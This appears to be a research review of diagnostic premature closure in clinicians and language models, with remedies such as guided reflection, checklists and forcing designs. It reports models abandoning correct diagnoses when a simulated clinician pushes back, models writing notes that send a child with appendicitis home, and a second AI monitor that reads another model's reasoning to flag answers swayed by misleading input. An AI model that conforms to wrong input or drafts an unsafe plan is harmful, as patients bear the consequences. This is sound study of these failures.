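Clinicians judged that 246 of the misleading next steps could harm a patient, and rated each by how serious the harm might be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest repeated 11.1%. These percentages imply only 27 potentially fatal steps, of which Gemini repeated three.

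These counts include bad suggestions that a model would have made without the clinician's input. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps was 34.2 percentage points higher than when it was given the case alone, while Gemini 3 Pro's was at most about half a point higher. The clinician's input therefore explains much of GPT-4o's overlap but very little of Gemini's.

### Resistance and stubbornness

In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute each model's final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one if it had been right.

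| Model | Loss after misleading reasoning, in points | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7–4.4 | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

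Suppose the clinician and the model disagree, one of them is right, and the model then switches to her answer. With GPT-4o, the switch multiplies the odds that she is right by about 1.03 (100/97), so it is almost no evidence that she is right. With GPT-5 at a reasoning setting, the switch multiplies the odds by about four, but that model also rejected almost three-quarters of the correct arguments.

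Some newer models resist bad input partly because they seldom change their answers, even when those answers are wrong. More reasoning reduced the damage from misleading input in GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lopez and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. They also used short, polished arguments, and some of the published cases may have been in the models' training data.

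A clinician can mislead a model simply by asserting a wrong answer. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave made-up evidence for a wrong answer or simply said that the answer was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose that answer 21% of the time with the made-up evidence and 49% of the time with the bare assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its responses to the bare assertion never mentioned the assertion.

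The source of the false sentence also mattered. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 points more often when the sentence came from an authority, 53 points more often when it had no particular source, and only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* also reports fairly small losses of 7 to 9 points when simulated patients gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a wrong self-diagnosis, though the much older GPT-3.5 lost 39 points. A model might therefore have discounted the remark about the bus driver's heart if the triage entry had attributed it to his wife, but the entry did not mention her.

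### Models that answer when they should ask

Hiding the physician's diagnosis from a model would not give it the missing information about the bus driver's knee operation. To get that information, the model would have to detect that something was missing and request it.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice questions and allowed five models to decline to answer. The models picked one of the remaining options about 70% of the time. Rates ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82% for Claude Opus 4.7, both on the same set of questions. A physician who asks a chatbot whether a breathless man has heart failure or pneumonia may also be leaving out the correct answer.

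Exam questions normally have a right answer, so this test may exaggerate the problem. Handler and colleagues therefore also examined 861 realistic health conversations, in which the models gave inappropriately direct answers 30% of the time on average. The rate depended on how dangerous the situation looked. When questions lacked context, the models answered without asking for more in 73% to 96% of the cases that seemed low-risk, and failed to advise urgent care in 5% to 36% of those that might be urgent.

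The low-risk figures probably overstate the problem, because any direct answer that didn't ask for clarification counted as premature closure, even if the advice was sensible. The scoring also relied on other AI models. Still, the contrast is worrying for a patient like the bus driver, because nothing in his note looked like an emergency.

A model can also name the right diagnosis and still go along with the wrong plan. Physicians designed 191 conversations to provoke unsafe answers. In one, a five-year-old had fever and classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, and some of their responses listed appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but went along with the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Across all 191 conversations, the models gave inappropriate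 guidance 78% of the time on average.

### Models that stop requesting tests

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) let models collect the evidence themselves. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and tested 32 models on them. Each case had three stages, from a first clinic visit to full genetic results. At every stage, a model could request evidence one item at a time or stop and submit a diagnosis and treatment plan.

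The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two stages but only 26% in the last, often leaving out genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69). That doesn't prove that requesting more information would have helped, because a better model may both request more tests and interpret them better.

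Of 323 first-stage diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right at the end. Part of this apparent anchoring comes from the scoring, because the last stage required a more specific answer, such as the exact genetic subtype of a leukemia. About half of the diagnoses that had started out right also lost full credit. Results also differed greatly between models, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

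Among the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, 91% of the samples met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, but average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%. Reasoning scores and accuracy were moderately correlated. A model that never requested the decisive test can still explain the results it has well, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation may not notice that the test is missing.

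There was no physician group for comparison, and the cases were much harder than ordinary ones. The bus driver needed only a common scan.

### Remedies tested on models

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,035 cases, revealing each case a piece at a time. When the models saw the diagnostic question at the start, they gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns, despite instructions to wait for enough information. Early laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer, much as the BNP result seemed to settle the bus driver's case.

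Showing the question last restored most of the lost accuracy. On US licensing-exam cases, the medical model Med42-v2-70B was right in 38.5% of its first answers and 68.3% of its final ones, but reached 79.0% when it saw the question last. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the figures were 76.5%, 94.8% and 95.0%. Answering early seems to have lowered the weaker model's final accuracy but barely affected the stronger model's. However, the models eventually saw all the evidence in every case, and a hospital record may be incomplete.

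**Withholding the clinician's diagnosis.** If a model readily conforms to the clinician's view, Lopez and colleagues recommend running it before she enters her list of diagnoses. Withholding the diagnosis is harder once treatment has begun. If "worsening heart failure" were deleted from the bus driver's note, the diuretic would still suggest it.

Lopez and colleagues also added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered the right diagnoses lost to misleading input without reducing the benefit of expert input. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, included the right diagnosis in 70.5% of runs on the case alone, 67.3% after misleading input, and 73.0% when the statement was added to the misleading input. The statement was less effective at getting models to rank the right diagnosis first, and GPT-5 still repeated many of the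 most dangerous next steps.

A physician who has settled on a diagnosis too early usually feels sure of it, so she is unlikely to add such a warning herself. Software could add it to every request, since the warning did not weaken the effect of good reasoning.

**Repeated sampling.** Another option is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Across the 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that were repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of moderately harmful steps from 54.6% to 23.0%. The starting figures count any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, so the improvement over a single answer would be smaller. The filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. For example, it would delete a CT scan for the bus driver if a model suggested it in only eight of the 20 runs.

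When Handler and colleagues instructed models to decline unless they were highly confident, the share of questions with no correct option that the models answered fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but did worse on questions that had a correct answer. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those. A similar prompt reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points in ordinary health conversations and by 9 to 20 in adversarial ones, where every model still failed more than half the time.

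A common way to challenge a diagnosis is to ask someone to argue against it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this on medical questions to which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the set of questions. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the researchers also retrieved documents containing counter-evidence, most wrong answers still didn't change, but 14.0% to 26.5% of them did, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones.

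**Monitoring the reasoning.** A second model could also look for signs that the first model's answer followed a misleading suggestion. In the experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad, an AI monitor caught 78% of such answers when it could read an open model's full reasoning and had guidance on what to look for. It also wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. It caught at most 32% when it could read only the final response. Leading AI companies do not release their models' full reasoning, so a hospital using their products would usually have only the response to check.

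### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second AI check may fail on the same patients as the first, even if the hospital buys it from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found similar overlap in medicine. They tested seven commercial and open systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, most of them orthopedic and involving scans. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option.

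The researchers picked cases they expected to defeat pattern matching and based some of the wrong options on answers that systems had already given. Both choices would increase shared errors. Overall, pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, modestly above the 66.8% expected by chance. The researchers may also sell evaluations based on the cases.

Some of that excess agreement may come from hard cases rather than from similarity between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The patient is no better off either way, but what the hospital should do depends on the cause. A model built differently might help if the first two share a gap in their training, but if the scan is too blurred for anyone to read, the hospital needs a better scan.

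Some mistakes are also clearly learned. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that every model that missed a question about the smallest human chromosome answered 22. The correct answer is 21, because scientists numbered the chromosomes before they could measure them accurately. The study found only five questions with shared errors of this kind, too few to show how common they are.

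Using different models can still help. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, compared teams of three copies of one model with a team of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team discussed cases under a supervising model. On rare diseases, the mixed team's ten suggestions included the right diagnosis in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the best single-model team. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 60, and the best single-model team in 59.

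In the hardest set of rare diseases, the mixed team found the diagnosis in nine of 40 cases that the best single model had missed, and it missed none that the single model had solved. In the other sets, it missed about 7% to 14% of the cases that the single model had solved, sometimes because the other models agreed on a wrong answer. A hospital that uses several models should therefore show clinicians a diagnosis that only one model suggests, even when the others agree on a different one. In the bus driver's case, one model's suggestion of an embolism would have been more useful than agreement among three models on heart failure.

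A physician may complement a model better than another model does. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), individual physicians named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model had missed it entirely. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) add in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that, in the same experiment, physicians' errors differed more from those of models than models' errors differed from one another. The physicians had answered without seeing the models' lists.

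Amoei and colleagues use an invented example to show how much shared errors reduce the value of a second check. In 1,000 cases, a clinician is wrong in 95 and a model in 75. Both are wrong in 15, so the model could expose 80 of the clinician's mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases, and the model could expose about 88. If they shared 60 errors, the model could expose only 35, even with the same accuracy.

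Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to count the errors shared by clinicians and the model on their own patients before buying it, which takes many cases. Under one limit they suggest, shared errors may not exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with unrelated errors would have only a 3% chance of passing an audit of 1,000 cases, because that audit would find too few shared errors for a precise estimate. With 20,000 cases, the chance rises to 60%.

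## Can training, reflection or checklists keep a diagnosis open?

A hospital can also teach its clinicians about bias, give them a procedure for questioning a diagnosis, or train them to use AI more critically. But the bus driver's chart lacked the two facts that would have exposed the mistake, so a remedy could have helped him only if it led someone to look for them.

### Bias or missing knowledge

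Researchers disagree about why a competent doctor settles on a diagnosis too early. Croskerry and others use the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and analytical. They think many errors begin as biases in intuitive thinking, and that a doctor who has learned about these biases can notice the danger, slow down and correct herself. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) defends this kind of teaching. It adds that such errors are hard to detect because clinicians reason quickly, rarely write down their steps and may not be aware of them.

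In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that fast and slow thinking both produce errors, and that the cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge. They deny that slow thinking is the cure. For example, a doctor who can't recall what distinguishes an embolism from heart failure gains little by spending another minute on the case.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The bus driver's physician knew about embolism but didn't think of it. Croskerry's side could call this a bias, and Norman's side could call it a failure to recall something she knew. They differ more clearly in what they would teach, and researchers have tested both approaches.

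### Teaching clinicians about bias

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, ran a controlled trial with 191 medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation. They taught 145 of the students strategies for questioning their first impressions, then tested everyone on computer cases. Two of the cases had more than one correct diagnosis, so a student who stopped after the first would miss something, as the bus driver's physician did. The teaching did not reduce errors, but the comparison group had only 46 students, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

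Reviews of the wider literature are not much more encouraging. In 2012, Graber and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce diagnostic error. *The final assessment and its association with field assessment* reports that they sorted the remedies into those that add knowledge and experience, those that improve reasoning, and tools such as decision support, and that they judged the evidence for them weak. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports that courses had made doctors more aware of biases, but that where researchers measured error rates, the rates had not changed.

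*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites one exception, a study in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better on five cases than a control group. But the study was a quasi-experiment, and its designers had built common biases into all five cases. A student who has just heard a lecture on anchoring knows to look for it in such a test, but has no such hint when reading a patient's chart.

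In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) found that a checklist used at the moment of decision did not clearly improve accuracy, although such a reminder might still work better than a course taken months earlier. After each case, the on-screen checklist, called SLOW, asked doctors and students whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Participants with the checklist got an average of 2.8 out of ten cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The confidence interval allows for a gain from the checklist, but of less than half a case. In the case designed to show diagnostic momentum, 4 of 37 participants with the checklist and 3 of 37 without it were right.

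Only about a quarter of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, which weakens the trial. The checklist also did not slow people down significantly, so some may have clicked through it. In separate interviews, doctors and students who thought aloud while using SLOW liked it, and some of those who still had the wrong diagnosis made safer plans. The trial counted only correct answers, so it could not detect that benefit. For example, a physician who still thought the bus driver had heart failure but ordered a scan to check for the worst case would have found the clot.

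### Guided reflection

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, psychologists in Rotterdam, developed a procedure that has doctors focus on the patient's findings instead of their own state of mind. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) describes the steps. The doctor writes down the most likely diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were true but that are missing. She does the same for each alternative, then draws a conclusion.

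If the bus driver's senior physician had done this in the morning, her table might have looked like this:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but not in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening heart failure | Four-year history, fluid in both lungs, high BNP, better after a diuretic | BNP was also high last spring, when he felt well | A reason for getting worse now, such as missed tablets |
| Pneumonia | Breathlessness | Better after a diuretic | Fever, cough |
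| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness that came on in one evening | Better after a diuretic | Recent surgery, one swollen calf, a clot on a CT scan |

The procedure works by making the doctor consider evidence that doesn't fit the diagnosis. The last column matters most for this, but it is also the easiest to misread. A finding that a written test case doesn't mention is usually absent, but one missing from a hospital chart may be missing because nobody looked for it.

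With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the odds of an embolism start at 1 to 90. If the physician takes the blank as proof that the patient has had no recent operation and has normal calves, the odds fall to about 1 to 126. If she checks at the bedside and finds a recent operation and an abnormal calf, they rise to 1 to 6. The same table can therefore lead her to close the diagnosis further or to reopen it, depending on whether she treats the last column as a result or as a list of things to check.

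Mamede's best-known test of the procedure is *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), an experiment on availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Thirty-six internal medicine residents first evaluated the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they worked through those four again using guided reflection.

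Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others, as one would expect if the earlier cases had misled them. After reflection, their score on the lookalikes rose to 2.03. First-year residents showed no sign of the bias, since they initially scored higher on the lookalikes than on the other cases. Yet reflection seems to have helped them too, as their score on the lookalikes rose from 2.03 to 2.31. No group took a second look without the reflection procedure, so some of the gain may have come from rereading the case.

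*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a 2016 systematic review, exaggerated this result by reporting the scores of 2.03 and 2.31 as odds ratios. Odds ratios that large would mean that reflection more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. If the scores are treated as shares of correct answers, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6 for second-year residents and 1.3 for first-years.

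Other experiments found benefits from reflection. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. Their accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on comparable cases that did not. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection removed this difference. In two other studies with residents, reflection improved accuracy on complex cases by nearly 40% or more compared with first impressions.

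The benefit of reflection depends on who is reflecting. It is small when the case is easy for the doctor and absent when the case is far beyond the doctor's knowledge. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, neither a short nor a long version made the students more accurate. This fits Norman's view that reflection can only draw on what a person already knows.

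The timing of reflection also matters. Mamede and Schmidt describe experiments in which people diagnosing skin conditions or reading heart tracings had to collect every finding before forming any hypothesis. They were no more accurate than people who relied on resemblance to earlier cases. Without a hypothesis to guide them, they listed more features of the wrong diseases. In the two studies of heart tracings, forming a quick diagnosis and then checking it worked better than either method.

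Doctors rarely do this checking unprompted. In one study that Mamede and Schmidt review, doctors could revisit any of their diagnoses but chose to revisit only 8% of them, although their accuracy was around 60%. The diagnoses they revised had started with below-average scores and improved a good deal, but were too few to raise the overall average much. Teaching the procedure may not make it a habit either. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied the procedure and explained it on video, but were no more accurate than a control group one to three weeks later.

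Requiring reflection for every patient would take a lot of time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial on Mamede's experiment by Stephen Pauker and John Wong, who wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical". They added that nobody had explained how a doctor should recognize the cases that need it. A doctor's own confidence may be a poor guide. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin conditions but hardly changed how sure they were.

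### Thinking again and looking again

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) tested whether reconsidering a diagnosis helps when doctors can't re-examine the patient. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, 191 internal medicine residents examined a mannequin that simulates heart and lung conditions, gave a diagnosis, and then checked it against a checklist. A random half could examine the mannequin again while using the checklist.

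The checklist helped only when residents could re-examine the patient, in this case a mannequin. Among residents who could, ten changed to the correct diagnosis and one to a wrong one. Among those who could not, two changed to the correct diagnosis and two to a wrong one. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on 15 changed answers. The second examination also did not make the residents' reports of the key findings more accurate, so it isn't clear what they gained from it.

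This experiment is close to the bus driver's situation, because a senior physician using a checklist in an office is like the residents who could not re-examine.

The content of the checklist also matters. In a study Mamede and Schmidt describe, students revised complex cases more accurately with a checklist about the medical problem, but a checklist of questions about their own reasoning, such as whether a bias had affected them, did not help. For breathlessness, "recent surgery?" would be a useful item because a physician can answer it only by asking the patient or finding the letter, whereas she can answer "Have I considered other diagnoses?" without gathering any new information.

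A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which clinicians reconsider the diagnosis, for example before a handover. The pause may do little by itself. Mamede and Schmidt review experiments in which doctors told to consider all the data took about 20 seconds longer per case and were no more accurate, though they doubt that 20 seconds is long enough to count as reflection. In another experiment, doctors who believed the cases were extremely complex improved their diagnoses by 27% compared with intuitive reasoning. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* finds limited evidence on how well strategies against cognitive error work in actual care.

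How much a checklist or time-out can change also depends on when it happens. At nine in the evening, a question about surgery could have led to a scan before anyone gave the bus driver a diuretic. The same question in the morning could still have revealed the clot, but he would have gone a night without treatment for it. A morning reviewer who only reads the note cannot answer the question.

### Practising the differences between similar diseases

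If Norman, Schmidt and Mamede are right, doctors should spend less time learning the names of biases and more time learning which findings separate one disease from another. Mamede and colleagues tested this in a 2020 trial with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

Each resident spent two hours on a set of cases involving either jaundice or chronic diarrhea. For each case, they compared the possible diagnoses in a table, much as in guided reflection, and marked which findings two diseases shared and which pointed to only one. For the bus driver, the high BNP would be a shared finding, while the swollen calf would point to only one disease. The residents then compared their tables with those of four experts and underlined what they had overlooked.

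A week later, in what looked like a separate study, the residents saw a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed six new cases, three that resembled the disease they had just seen but had other causes, and three that did not resemble it. Each resident had practised only one of the two sets of diseases, so the results fall into four groups. Scores run from 0 to 1.

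| Preparation a week earlier | No misleading case just before | Misleading case just before |
|---|---|---|
| Practised these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Practised the other diseases | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The misleading case lowered accuracy only for diseases that residents had not practised. Without a misleading case, practice made no significant difference. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute. A recent case did cause errors, as Croskerry's side would expect, but knowledge of the diseases prevented them without any teaching about bias.

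*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports another experiment that supports the same conclusion. Residents had at most two seconds to decide whether a finding belonged to a disease. Those who did better on the distinguishing findings averaged 0.35 biased diagnoses in four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who did worse. The researchers measured this knowledge instead of teaching it, so the better group may also have been stronger in other ways.

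The Brazilian trial lasted just a week, and Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need repeated sessions. The training protects doctors only on the diseases they have practised. If each common complaint took two hours, one round covering 30 of them would take 60 hours. Even the trained residents scored only 0.40. The trial also tested only bias from a recent case, not bias from a label in the chart or an AI's suggestion.

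Still, this training can help earlier in a case than a form completed at the end. A doctor who has practised telling embolism from heart failure can use that knowledge at the first examination, where it can prompt her to ask about surgery and compare the patient's calves. The trial could not test this because the written cases supplied every finding. Mamede and colleagues argue that bias would probably do more damage when doctors have to gather the findings themselves.

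### Requiring an answer before the AI's

Designers can also build a pause into the software. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this on 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered advice that was right in 75% of cases. In one version, participants had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise. In another, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups got either no advice or immediate advice with an explanation.

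The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove:

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | One of the three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs prevented less than half of the damage from wrong advice, and they also seem to have made participants less accurate when the advice was correct. If one question in four had wrong advice, the overall figures imply that participants given correct advice picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. This is why overall accuracy was almost the same.

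The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants tended to resist wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit of forcing designs was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they got both choices right 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. For the other participants, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

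The participants in that study were laypeople looking at meals, and doctors have more knowledge with which to defend a first answer. The medical trials described earlier suggest that this matters. Veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output almost always kept their findings, while junior endocrinologists who did the same moved closer to the AI than those who saw its output from the start.

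In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26.

The students who started with the weakest answers gained most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Since they all heard the lecture and ranked the diagnoses first, the results don't show whether either step protected anyone.

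### Training doctors to use AI

The largest reported benefit comes from a trial of physicians trained to use language models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 physicians in Pakistan who completed this training and then diagnosed up to six written cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use a language model as well as their ordinary resources. The physicians with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others, and took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

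Both groups in the Pakistan trial had the training, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model. It cannot show that training is why physicians there gained more than the US physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, who gained only about two points from a language model. The physicians in Pakistan also had much more room to improve, because they scored far lower without AI than the US physicians, who scored 74%. The participants, the cases or the marking must therefore have differed considerably between the trials. To measure what training adds, researchers would have to give everyone the model and train only a random half.

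Training may help physicians get more out of a good model without protecting them from a bad answer. In the trial with planted errors, also in Pakistan, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when the advice was flawed. A course could include practice on wrong advice, so that physicians learn which kinds of cases their own system gets wrong. Like the Brazilian exercise, this would teach specific knowledge instead of general caution.

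### AI that argues against the diagnosis

Schmidt and Mamede (2023), in *Improving diagnostic decision support through deliberate reflection*, propose building guided reflection into software. A physician would systematically review the patient's findings in light of her initial diagnosis. Their paper is a proposal, not a trial. A language model could go further and argue against the physician's diagnosis.

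Two of the 2026 trials described earlier offer indirect support for having an AI argue against the working diagnosis. Everett and colleagues' AI criticized each of the clinician's diagnoses, and clinicians who had answered first improved far more often than they got worse. But the AI also gave its own diagnoses and next steps, so the criticism may have contributed little. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians became more accurate when a reminder of their responsibility appeared after they disagreed with the AI. The reminder contained no medical argument, so the pause or the warning may have been enough to improve accuracy. Neither trial compared an AI that argues against the working diagnosis with one that gives the same information neutrally.

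An AI that always objects will also object to correct diagnoses. In the experiment with unanimous AI answers, counter-evidence changed roughly 20% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. Suppose doctors responded the same way and 85 of every 100 working diagnoses were right. Objections would change three of the 15 wrong diagnoses and three or four of the 85 right ones, for no overall benefit. If only 60 were right, objections would change eight of the 40 wrong diagnoses and two or three of the 60 right ones. Doctors may respond differently from models, but these figures are a reason to save objections for doubtful diagnoses.

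An objection is less burdensome if it leads to a question instead of a new diagnosis. In the bus driver's case, a program could have asked whether he had had surgery in the past month, and his wife would have known the answer.
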